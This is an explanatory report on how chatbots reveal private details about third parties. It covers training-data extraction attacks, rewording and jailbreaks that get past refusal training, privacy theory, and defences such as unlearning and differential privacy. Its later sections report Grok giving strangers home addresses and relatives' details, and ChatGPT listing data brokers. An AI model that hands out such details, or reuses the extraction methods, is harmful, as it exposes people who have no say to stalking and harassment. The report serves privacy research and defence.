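# Privacy harms from coaxing a chatbot into revealing withheld information about third parties

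## What a chatbot can know about other people and how it withholds it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can hold, find or work out private facts about people who take no part in the conversation. Their developers train them to withhold many of those facts, but the training does not always work. For example, a stranger might ask for the mobile number of a named woman who is not a public figure. The chatbot might refuse because contact details are private, then give the number when the stranger rewords the request. The stranger would have her number without breaking into a database, and she may never find out unless the stranger calls.

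Coaxing means getting a chatbot to reveal what it first withheld, or what its developer meant it to withhold. A follow-up question can be enough. The most extreme form is a jailbreak, which is input written to make a model break its developer's rules. The woman in the example is the third party, whose information is revealed and who has no say in the conversation. Her number is personal data, which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The safeguards that could have protected her depend a good deal on how the chatbot got the number.

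### Four routes to a fact

The oldest worry is that the model behind a chatbot may have memorised personal information. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word and stores what it learns in a very large set of numbers called parameters. Memorisation means storing specific training text in those parameters so that the model can later reproduce it, and it happens most readily with text that occurs many times. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that the company's models retain no copies of their training data, but also that answers may include personal information about people who appear repeatedly on the public internet. Both statements can be true because a model can produce a phone number in response to a question even though it contains no file that lists phone numbers.

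A chatbot with web search can reveal information about people that it never memorised. It runs searches, reads the results and summarises them, and it can find more than most people would by searching themselves. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) shows ChatGPT's "deep research" feature finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. Many sites accept a pet's name as proof of identity when a user loses a password. Some of the pages that a search finds belong to data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people. *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, points to screenshots in which xAI's chatbot Grok credited a data broker for some of the home addresses it gave out.

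Sometimes a model infers a fact that nobody has written down. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reuses an example from earlier research in which a blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and about a price in a shop, and recalls watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these clues, a language model can conclude that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 living in Melbourne. The post contains neither her age nor her city, so a search for either would have missed it.

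The remaining way a chatbot can learn about other people is through the email, calendars and files that users now link to it. Many of these assistants are agents, language models that use such tools over many steps. Mireshghallah and Li list the user as the victim when an agent leaks. But an inbox also holds other people's private information, and a friend who once wrote about her divorce never agreed to let an agent read it. Agents can also infer sensitive facts from this material. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a test of 288 invented cases in which a sensitive fact appears in no single past session and emerges only when the agent combines several. The test measures whether the agent reveals that fact during an ordinary task that doesn't require it.

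Researchers have studied these routes unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% were about leakage of training data, 5.8% about inference, 2.0% about leaks through agents and retrieved documents, and 0.2% about gathering scattered public facts about a person. Most of the rest dealt with breaches and data handling at the company running the chatbot, which don't require anyone to coax the model. Mireshghallah and Li conclude that the most pressing harms are in the areas studied least. The count can't establish that, since it measures research, not harm, and several tests of agents' privacy have appeared since it ended. It does suggest that a low rate of memorised leaks would be poor evidence that a chatbot protects other people's privacy.

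A chatbot can also be wrong. It may invent a number that happens to be somebody's, or attach a real number to the wrong name. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a British case in which a user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private citizen's phone number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a similar case from November 2026, in which a Spanish engineer had at least eight misdirected contacts in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses. None of these users wanted private information. It is often hard to tell from the outside whether a chatbot invented a number or retrieved it, and the effect on the person who answers the phone is much the same.

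### What each layer of withholding can stop

Developers use several layers of protection to keep these facts from the person asking, starting with the training data. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) says the company first excludes known sources of personal information, such as data aggregators, then removes duplicate text so that the model is less likely to learn about private individuals, and finally runs a tool that detects and masks personal details in what remains. A model cannot reproduce from memory a detail that was never in its training data.

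Filtering does not remove all personal information from the training data, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes it only as a way to "reduce" such information. The limits of a related tool suggest why. In 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal data in text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*, it covers eight categories of data, has trouble with languages other than English, and comes with advice to have a human check sensitive material. Even a perfect filter would leave three of the four routes open, because a chatbot could still find personal information on the web or in someone's inbox, or infer it.

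Refusal, the trained habit of declining certain requests, is meant to cover those gaps. OpenAI's *Consumer privacy* describes training models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as addresses or contact details, and the company's 2025 document extends this to data that is already online. Refusal is therefore the most versatile layer, because it can work on any route. Coaxing targets it because it changes only how the model responds to a request. After the model declines, the memorised digits are still in its parameters, the web page is still up, and the email is still in the mailbox. Rewording the request can be enough to get the number if the model hasn't learned to recognise the new wording as a request for private data.

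Chatbots are inconsistent about withholding contact details, as a small test by a journalist shows. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. Four refused, but ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years and then an old home address, apparently both from a document he had once sent to a US government agency. When he asked for another number, it gave one that belonged to a different Matt Novak. Gemini refused to give his number but answered a differently framed question about one he gives out freely. The test can't establish a failure rate, because it involved one man asking about himself, and journalists are more public than most people. But OpenAI had listed contact details among the things its models learn to withhold, and ChatGPT gave them out at the first request.

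Refusal also depends on the model detecting that a request is for private information. The customers who reached the Spanish engineer had asked the chatbot for a pharmacy, which no sensible rule would have it refuse.

A developer can add an output filter, separate software that checks the model's answer and blocks it before or while the user sees it. Its main advantage over refusal is that it works on the answer, however the user phrased the question. It can catch anything with a recognisable form, such as a phone number or a passport number, but much private information has no such form. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) includes a case in which an agent drafts a message for a shared work channel and addresses a man called Charles as "Dad". No redaction rule would flag the draft, yet it tells the whole channel that the two are father and child. The study's audit caught the word because it took into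 account who would read the message, instead of checking it against a list of forbidden items. It then let a reworded greeting through. The case suggests that filters can do more than match patterns, though a filter that assesses relationships can misjudge them.

The last layer keeps the fact out of the model's reach. A search tool that never opens a data broker's pages cannot copy an address from them, though the same address may appear on an old personal website. Software can pass an office assistant only the files that the person asking is entitled to read, so protecting the other files does not depend on the model's judgement. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) favours enforcing such limits outside the model, and notes research in which instructions hidden in retrieved documents diverted models from their task.

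An assistant shared by several people must also keep each person's private information from the others. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests this by planting private facts in files with dull names, such as a half-completed loan application, and checking whether an agent that finds the facts saves them to another user's memory store. Survey answers from real people determine which kinds of facts count as private for each user. Because these differ between users, a single list of secrets would not work for everyone.

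Limits on access are also imperfect because the assistant often needs the material. An email assistant, for example, has to read email. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can correctly refuse a direct request for a secret in the text it is working from and still leak information about it in other output. Limits on files or searches also don't cover what the model has already memorised.

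### How much coaxing it takes

The effort behind a disclosure varies widely. Sometimes the user asks once and the chatbot answers despite its developer's stated aim, as ChatGPT did with Novak. Repeating the question, narrowing it or returning to it later in the conversation takes slightly more effort, and pleas and false pretexts take more again. Novak told Grok that it was a matter of life and death, and told Claude that he had been given the number before and had forgotten it, but both still refused. Jailbreaking takes the most effort, requiring deliberate work and usually some knowledge of how models fail.

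Disclosures that follow a polite request and disclosures that follow a jailbreak should be counted separately. If a chatbot reveals something after a single polite follow-up, anyone with a grudge can get it without special skill, whereas a disclosure that took an elaborate jailbreak is better evidence of what skilled attackers can do. Jailbreak disclosures are also harder to measure than they seem. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026) describes an automated auditor for replies to jailbreaks, and much of its work is determining whether a reply contains a real private detail, repeats one the user typed in, or makes up a medical history for a real person. Counting all of these as leaks overstates how much true information came out. The invented histories should still be counted, but separately, since a false story about a named person's drug use can also do damage.

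A chatbot can also draw personal information out of its own user, a separate problem that is easy to confuse with coaxing. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built chatbots to do this and tested them in a randomised trial with 502 participants. The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than the benign ones, and those that exploited the social side of disclosure were the most effective while raising little suspicion. Ordinary chatbots can also draw out information, though to a lesser degree. One woman quoted in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) called ChatGPT "the only place where it would proactively ask me for information".

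When users tell a chatbot about themselves, they are the ones at risk and can stop typing. The person exposed by coaxing does not know that the conversation is taking place, so she cannot refuse, correct a mistake or object. The two problems overlap when a user confides something about a friend and the assistant stores it.

### When a flow of information is proper

Some disclosures of personal information are wrong, but people share phone numbers all the time and usually nobody minds. The most widely used account of the difference is contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as health care, work or friendship. Because this definition does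 not require secrecy, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy.

Five parameters describe a flow: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about (the subject), what type of information it is, and the condition under which it is passed on (the transmission principle). Consent is the familiar condition, but Nissenbaum lists many others, including "in confidence", "required by law" and "reciprocal". She holds that no one can judge a flow until all five parameters are specified, because a description that omits one is ambiguous. A woman might give her mobile number to her employer when she starts a job, and a chatbot might later give the same number to a man she has never met.

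| Parameter | At work | Through the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | The same employee |
| Sender | The employee herself | A chatbot |
| Recipient | Her employer | A stranger |
| Type of information | Her mobile number | The same number |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for work matters | On request, without her knowledge or consent |

The two columns match in two rows and differ in three. Asking only whether a mobile number is sensitive gives the same answer for both columns, which will be wrong for one of them. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) finds that some language model studies have this problem, invoking the theory but using only some of its parameters or mentioning none. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) uses a better-controlled design that changes one parameter at a time. In its example,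 a coworker knows about Jordan's chronic illness, and only the person asking changes, from a medical specialist to a relative, an employer, a stranger and a journalist.

Suppose the employer had posted a staff list online and the chatbot found the number there. Nissenbaum's discussion of court records suggests that the number being public would not by itself justify revealing it. Court records were always open to anyone who went to the courthouse, but putting them online changed the conditions on which people could get the same information about the same people.

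The sender is less obvious. The table lists the chatbot, but Chen and colleagues, who apply the five parameters to a stranger building a profile of someone, assign that role to whoever published the original page. For them, the wrong is that somebody released the information for a limited purpose and the stranger broke that condition by using it for another. Nissenbaum describes senders by their social roles, and a chatbot has no settled one. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider treat a breach of a norm as a violation only at first sight, and they call for further evaluation both of breaches and of flows that no existing norm covers. Whether the theory handles chatbots well is disputed, but the answer hardly affects the verdict in the employee's case, since she gave her number for work and a stranger now has it.

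The table also helps explain false pretexts. A stranger who claims to be her colleague is lying about the recipient, and one who claims to have her permission is lying about the transmission principle. If either claim were true, sharing the number might be appropriate. An employer can look up who is calling, but a chatbot in an ordinary conversation usually has only what the user has typed.

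## Contact details memorised in training

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues report getting the language model GPT-2 to reproduce a stranger's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers contacted the person before publishing and got permission to use the example, with the details partly masked.

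The researchers found this person's details without looking for anyone in particular. They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages, picked out 1,800 that looked likely to be copies, and checked those against the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. They found memorised text in 604 of them. Most of it was harmless, such as news headlines, software licences and error logs. Thirty-two passages contained contact information, half of it for businesses and half for private individuals. The experiment showed that a model could leak strangers' details, but not that an attacker could name a person and get her number. It also didn't establish how much GPT-2 had memorised in total, since the team read only a small fraction of the output.

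The training text all came from the public web, but Carlini and colleagues still count the example as a breach of contextual integrity, because the person had posted the details as contact information for a software project and GPT-2 reproduced them in an unrelated context. Carlini and colleagues also found memorised text that had since disappeared from the pages it came from. Someone who takes her number off a website still has no way to remove it from a model that has already memorised it.

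### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

GPT-2 continued the text a user typed and had no training in refusal. ChatGPT had such training, and at first it seemed to work. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of web text. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to long passages copied word for word. The researchers then found an attack that made ChatGPT emit training text about 150 times as often.

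The researchers spent $200 in fees to extract more than 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT. One was the email signature of a real founder and chief executive, which included a mobile number and an email address, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised personal data. News reports repeated that figure, which describes outputs produced under attack. An ordinary user in 2023 would have seen far less of this data.

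In another test, more informative about refusal, the team gave ChatGPT the opening of each of the 1,000 longest passages it had already emitted. It completed 3.5% of them, while a closely related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. The training had therefore hidden most of the memorised text without removing it, so an auditor using ordinary tests would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised almost nothing.

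The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI patched it, and ChatGPT refused when 404 Media tried the attack. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) raise the count to 27,171 passages for the same $200, and add 23 from Google's Gemini for $113. They accept that the patch stopped that attack, but say that the underlying weakness remains.

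In autumn 2023, a team that included Rui Zhu, a doctoral candidate at Indiana University Bloomington, targeted employees of the New York Times. It obtained business and personal email addresses for more than 30 of them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. White, who worked at the newspaper, writes in *How Strangers Got My Email Address From ChatGPT's Model* that he learned of this when Zhu emailed him. The team had used OpenAI's interface for outside programmers, where the model answered requests that the public chatbot would have refused. OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse such requests, but the team had got around that protection.

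White's work address was no secret, so the harm to him was slight. A reprint of the article, Oman Observer's *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), reports that 80% of the work addresses on the list were correct, while many of the personal ones were a few characters off or entirely wrong. The work addresses may have appeared more often in the training data. Alternatively, because employers usually build addresses from staff names by a fixed pattern, the model may have learned the pattern and produced correct addresses that it never stored.

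### Why models memorise

Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to whatever comes next in the text. General knowledge of English is usually enough to do this fairly well, but it doesn't help with a phone number. A model that processes a ten-digit number one digit at a time and hasn't memorised it can at best give each digit a probability of about one in ten, or one in ten billion for the whole number. (Real numbers are a little easier because area codes are predictable.) Training error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, so the number adds 10 × ln 10, or about 23, to the error. If the model has memorised the number, it adds almost nothing. Memorising the digits is the only way to bring that error down, which is why a model can end up storing rare, random-looking strings exactly. The longest such string that Carlini and colleagues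 list has 87 characters and appeared in only one training document, ten times.

Before 2020 many researchers thought that large models would memorise very little, because they do hardly any better on their training text than on new text. A model that has memorised its training text normally does much better on it. GPT-2's error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text. Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure is an average, which can hide a small number of memorised examples on which the model does abnormally well.

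Language models are more likely to memorise strings that occur often in their training data, and larger models memorise more. Carlini and colleagues found a document in GPT-2's training data that listed many web links, some of them hundreds of times. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times. A medium version reproduced about half of those, and the smallest reproduced none. Each time a string recurs, training can adjust the parameters further towards it. Training on the whole dataset several times has a similar effect, and Nasr and colleagues suspect this partly explains why ChatGPT leaked so much.

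### Telling a leak from a lookalike

Nasr and colleagues call a training example *extractably memorised* if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. An example is *discoverably memorised* if the model produces it when given the exact training text that came just before it. Discoverable memorisation is easier to measure, but a stranger who wants a woman's phone number rarely has the words that preceded it on a web page. In a sample from one open model, GPT-Neo 6B, the researchers extracted about 35% of the discoverably memorised passages, as well as 618 that the test for discoverable memorisation had not found.

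To test whether a model reveals memorised contact details, the tester has to know what its training data contained. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) therefore tested seven older open models that had all learned from the same public collection of text, which includes emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers compiled a list of 86,689 real email addresses and 27,262 real phone numbers from these emails. They queried each model 5,000 times per run and compared the output with the list.

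The largest model, GPT-J-6B, produced on average 374 distinct addresses per run that were on the list, from prompts that contained no names and no text from any real email. Altogether it wrote 4,963 different strings that looked like email addresses, so only about 7.5% were verified. A smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, did much worse on prompts that asked for contact details more directly. Only 27 of its 1,632 strings were real addresses, and 15 of the 939 phone numbers it wrote were on the list.

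This is why a count of address-like text is a poor measure of leakage. A model given the start of a sentence such as "please write to" will nearly always continue with something in the form of an address, whether or not the address exists. An earlier study with the same model and number of queries reported 245 email addresses without checking them against the training data. Makhlouf and colleagues can't say how many were real, but their own results suggest a small share. Their verified count, however, is a lower bound, because it misses any real address that came from somewhere other than Enron.

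The comparison between models confirms the effect of size. Four of the seven belong to one family, Pythia, and differ only in their number of parameters. With 160 million parameters, a Pythia model produced 6 verified addresses per run; with 410 million, 88; and with 1.4 billion, 263. The effect of repetition is even clearer when the results of all the runs are combined:

| Times the email address occurs in the training data | Addresses in the data | Addresses recovered | Share recovered |
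|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The rate for phone numbers follows the same pattern, rising from 1.4% for those that occur once to 26.3% for those that occur 46 times or more. An address in an email signature can easily occur 50 times without anyone publishing it 50 times, because every message and quoted reply repeats it. These figures are fairly reassuring for somebody whose number appears on one or two web pages, but much less so for an estate agent or a press officer.

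A chatbot that gives a verified address may still have guessed it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the leakage in earlier studies came from clues in the prompt. If a prompt contains a person's name and employer, the model may only be filling in a familiar pattern. To measure how much a prompt reveals, Luo and colleagues find the longest run of characters that it shares with the correct answer and divide the length of that run by the length of the answer, with adjustments for emails and phone numbers. A score near 1 means that the prompt nearly gave the answer away.

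Researchers tested three multilingual models on contact details in 32 languages. When they gave the largest model the text that came before each item in its training data, it reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The email addresses it got right had an average score of 0.90, against 0.50 for those it missed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong clues, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

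This is a serious objection to studies that supply a name and ask for an address, and it may well explain some of the New York Times list. It is a weaker objection to the Enron results from prompts with no names, though a model could still combine a common first name, a common surname and the company's domain and happen to produce a real employee's address. Phone numbers are harder to guess, but those in a single office often differ only in their last few digits. Makhlouf and colleagues accept that some of their verified addresses may be guesses of this kind, but reply that the model reveals a real person's contact details either way. That seems right for the person exposed, but the difference matters to the developer, because removing an address from the training data does not stop a model from guessing it.

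### Newer models

The models in these tests are old and mostly small. The best recent evidence on commercial systems concerns books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and measured how much of a book each would reproduce almost word for word. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The other two models required a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reproduced 95.8% of the novel, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers notified the four companies in September. When they checked again in December, the procedure still worked on some of the models.

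Two years after the attack on ChatGPT, the safeguards on leading chatbots still did not reliably hold back memorised text. This doesn't show that the same chatbots would have given out phone numbers from memory. The web contains many copies and quotations of Harry Potter, yet most of the researchers' attempts on eleven books still in copyright yielded 10% or less. A private person's number may appear there only twice. A test with novels also doesn't measure how well the models refuse requests for contact details.

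In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, about 28 public figures, including judges, politicians and technology executives, and told it not to search the internet. It gave a precise birthday for all of them, a consistent email address for 58% and a consistent home address for 54%. Consistent answers may still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake, and public figures' details probably appear in training data more often than other people's. The result is good evidence that Llama 3.2 will answer such questions, but weaker evidence that its answers reveal where anyone lives.

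The newest commercial models have become harder to test for this kind of leak. Their developers do not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot check a model's output against it. Most chatbots can also search the web, so when one gives out a real phone number, as several reportedly did in 2026, the number may have come from a live page rather than the training data.

### Deduplication and unlearning

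Removing repeated text before training, as OpenAI does, has helped only slightly in practice, though the Enron figures suggest it could help a lot. If an address that occurs 50 times carried the same risk as one that occurs once, the chance of recovering it would fall from about one in four to one in 600. Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without deduplication. For the version with 1.4 billion parameters, deduplication reduced the estimated number of extractable passages by about 5%, and for a larger version it made almost no difference. The share of output that was memorised text rose slightly in both.

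Nasr and colleagues blame deduplication that was too coarse. GPT-2's developers had also removed duplicate documents, but this did nothing about strings that occurred dozens of times within one document. Contact details are a further difficulty because two emails from the same person may share only a signature, so software that looks for duplicate documents will keep both emails and both copies of the phone number. To reduce the repetition, a developer has to find the number itself, and might as well mask it then.

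Deduplication also can't help once a model has been trained. Retraining a large model without one woman's phone number would be very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove information from a trained model, which is called unlearning. Most unlearning methods continue the training but raise the model's error on the unwanted text instead of lowering it. Ha and colleagues review the evidence and find that these methods tend to suppress the text without removing it. Other researchers have recovered such text by rewording the question or by training the model briefly on related material. The review also finds that unlearning can damage unrelated knowledge, because a model stores unrelated facts in overlapping parameters.

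Simple tests can miss memorised contact details. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a filter blocked every exact copy of the training text, yet the model still reproduced the memorised information in slightly altered form. A developer who checked only for exact copies would have concluded that the problem was solved. Similarly, a test that looks for a phone number only in its original format could miss the same digits in another format.

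Ha and colleagues propose overwriting the fact instead. Their tool, Whiteout, trains the model on about ten invented examples that attach a false birthday, email address or home address to the person's name. The model keeps its knowledge of the person and of dates and streets in general, but links her to the wrong date or street. In tests on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, this stopped the models from revealing the real detail in response to direct questions, indirect questions and jailbreaks, with little effect on their other abilities.

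The results are promising, but the person exposed has to find out that the model has memorised her address, prove who she is and what the address is, and repeat this with every developer. The tests also assume that the address is no longer on the web, where a chatbot with a search tool could look it up. The method also deliberately makes the model state something false about her. Ha and colleagues choose addresses that don't exist, so that nobody else gets the visitors, and they acknowledge that the same technique could plant damaging falsehoods. None of these methods settles the legal dispute over whether a model that has memorised personal data is itself personal data, and so subject to erasure.

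### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits memorisation during training and comes with a mathematical guarantee. The idea is that a model should turn out much the same whether or not any one record was in the training data. Let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

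Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is small, adding the record can hardly change the probability of any result, beyond a small extra allowance, δ. To achieve this, the developer limits how far any one example can move the parameters at each training step, then adds random noise.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), an open model with one billion parameters, was trained this way from the start. Its published guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words.

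Suppose that a woman's phone number occurs in exactly one of these sequences, and let S be the set of all models that answer a certain question with her number. If training without that sequence would produce a model in S only by luck, the probability is about one in ten billion, or 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, under the guarantee training with the sequence raises this probability to at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than one in a billion and low enough that her number is safe for practical purposes.

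Now suppose that it occurs in several sequences. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) notes that a guarantee for single sentences becomes weaker for a person who contributed several, and the same applies here. To compare training with all k sequences and training with none, one has to remove them one at a time. Each removal allows another factor of e^ε and another δ. If p is the probability without any of them, the limit after k removals is

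e^(kε) · p + δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

With VaultGemma's values and p = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives:

| Sequences containing the number | Total ε | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 14 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | 24 | No limit (the formula exceeds 1) |

Once her number appears in twelve sequences, the guarantee no longer offers it any meaningful protection. Fewer than twelve web pages can produce that many sequences, because VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times, though most fewer than three, and their guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Two pages on the most heavily sampled sites could be enough. Carlini and colleagues foresaw the difficulty in 2020. Ideally, the guarantee would protect each person instead of each passage, but text from the open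 web carries no labels to show whose details it contains.

These figures are limits on the worst case, and actual leakage may be much lower. Google tested VaultGemma on roughly a million samples of its training data, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. It found no memorisation, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison showed some. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a model trained with differential privacy learns a fact only if it recurs several times. So the protection probably extends to facts repeated more often than the proof covers, though nobody can say exactly how much more often. The proof gives the least protection to the phone numbers that recur most often, which are also the most at risk in an ordinary model.

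Differential privacy also makes models worse. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, against 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Its developers judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. This loss of performance is probably the main reason Ha and colleagues think leading developers are unlikely to adopt the method. Applying it only to the last stage of training, for example on a company's own records, does less harm to performance but leaves everything the model learned from the web unprotected.

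Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained with differential privacy made more false statements, rather than just leaving out what they hadn't learned. The researchers trained GPT-J on new Wikipedia articles about AI and had it write about the same topics. An automated check judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The differences are modest, and the drop from ordinary training to ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these articles, though human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's writing. The study tested encyclopedia articles, not contact details. If the pattern carries over, a model trained with differential privacy may be more likely to make up a number when asked for someone's phone number.

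## Home addresses and phone numbers given to strangers

Chatbots can also find contact details through web search. In late November 2025, the American media entrepreneur Dave Portnoy posted a photograph of his vandalised front lawn on the social network X. Another user liked the mailbox and asked Grok where the place was. Grok replied publicly with what appeared to be Portnoy's home address. Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, compared the address with street-level photographs and found what looked like the same yard. X's counter showed more than 1.3 million views, and the reply was still up when Wilkins wrote. Doxxing means revealing a person's address, contact details or identity without consent, in a way that exposes them to harm.

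Portnoy is famous, and newspapers had already written about his house. A few days later, the technology news site Futurism tested whether Grok would also give out the addresses of people who are not famous.

### Thirty-three names

The reporters gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. They used requests of a few words and no jailbreak. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports these results:

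| What Grok's answer contained | Number of names |
|---|---|
| The person's correct, current home address | 10 |
| A correct but outdated home address | 7 |
| A correct work address | 4 |
| Addresses or other details of different people | About 12 |
| A flat refusal | 1 |

The categories may overlap because an answer that lists several people can include the right one, so the sum of the rows would not be meaningful.

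Grok often supplied more than the reporters had asked for, including current phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. One answer named several of a person's children. Twice, Grok offered a choice between two versions of its answer, a comparison developers commonly use to learn which answers people prefer. Both versions were lists of people with their contact details, and one contained the current address of the person the reporters had named.

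Ten out of 33 is 30%, but a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. One standard way to express it is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of names, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 10/33 and n = 33, the interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 47%. The interval for refusals is narrower. One refusal in 33 gives a range of about 0.5% to 15%, so Grok's true refusal rate for such requests was very unlikely to be as high as one in five.

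Both calculations assume a random sample, and the 33 names almost certainly weren't one. The reporters had to know where a person lived to mark an address as correct, which favours friends, colleagues and people whose addresses are easy to confirm. Harrison Dupré does not say how the team chose the names, but describes the people as everyday Americans. Selling home addresses is largely legal in the United States, so the rate might be much lower in a country with stricter rules. It might also be much lower for people with very common names.

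The rate might also be higher for the people most at risk. The reporters counted what Grok returned when given only a name. When Grok found several people with similar names, it asked for more information to narrow the search, and a former partner would know the person's age, old addresses and relatives.

xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment, though its terms of service prohibit using Grok to violate a person's privacy. The story spread quickly through the Spanish-language press. An entry in an international database of AI incidents, OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, classes the disclosures as harm that has already happened. Software wrote that entry from the news coverage, so it does not independently confirm the test.

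### The chatbots that refused

Futurism's reporters made similar requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and all three declined, citing privacy. Harrison Dupré doesn't say how many names they tried, so we can't estimate how often these chatbots fail. But the comparison does show that refusing was feasible, since chatbots from three of xAI's competitors did so.

Claude and Gemini also refused when Novak asked for his own phone number five months later, in May 2026. This time ChatGPT gave him an old one, while Grok refused and recognised that he was asking about himself. xAI may have tightened Grok's rules in the meantime, or Grok may treat phone numbers differently from addresses, or journalists differently from other people. One man's test can't show which of these explains the change. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, refused to give Novak's number however often he asked, yet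 readily gave out his user name on the messaging app Signal, which a stranger could also use to reach him.

In a smaller test for EPIC in January 2026, Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused. Sherman named no target, so even a chatbot with no safeguards would have had no address to reveal. The refusals are evidence of how the chatbots handle the topic, but Futurism's requests, which used real names, are better evidence of how they handle requests about a particular person.

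Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find a home address. Gemini named several companies that sell addresses. ChatGPT described such companies without naming any and noted that their information is often out of date, but it listed ten when Sherman asked for names. Both chatbots warned that using an address to harass or threaten someone is illegal.

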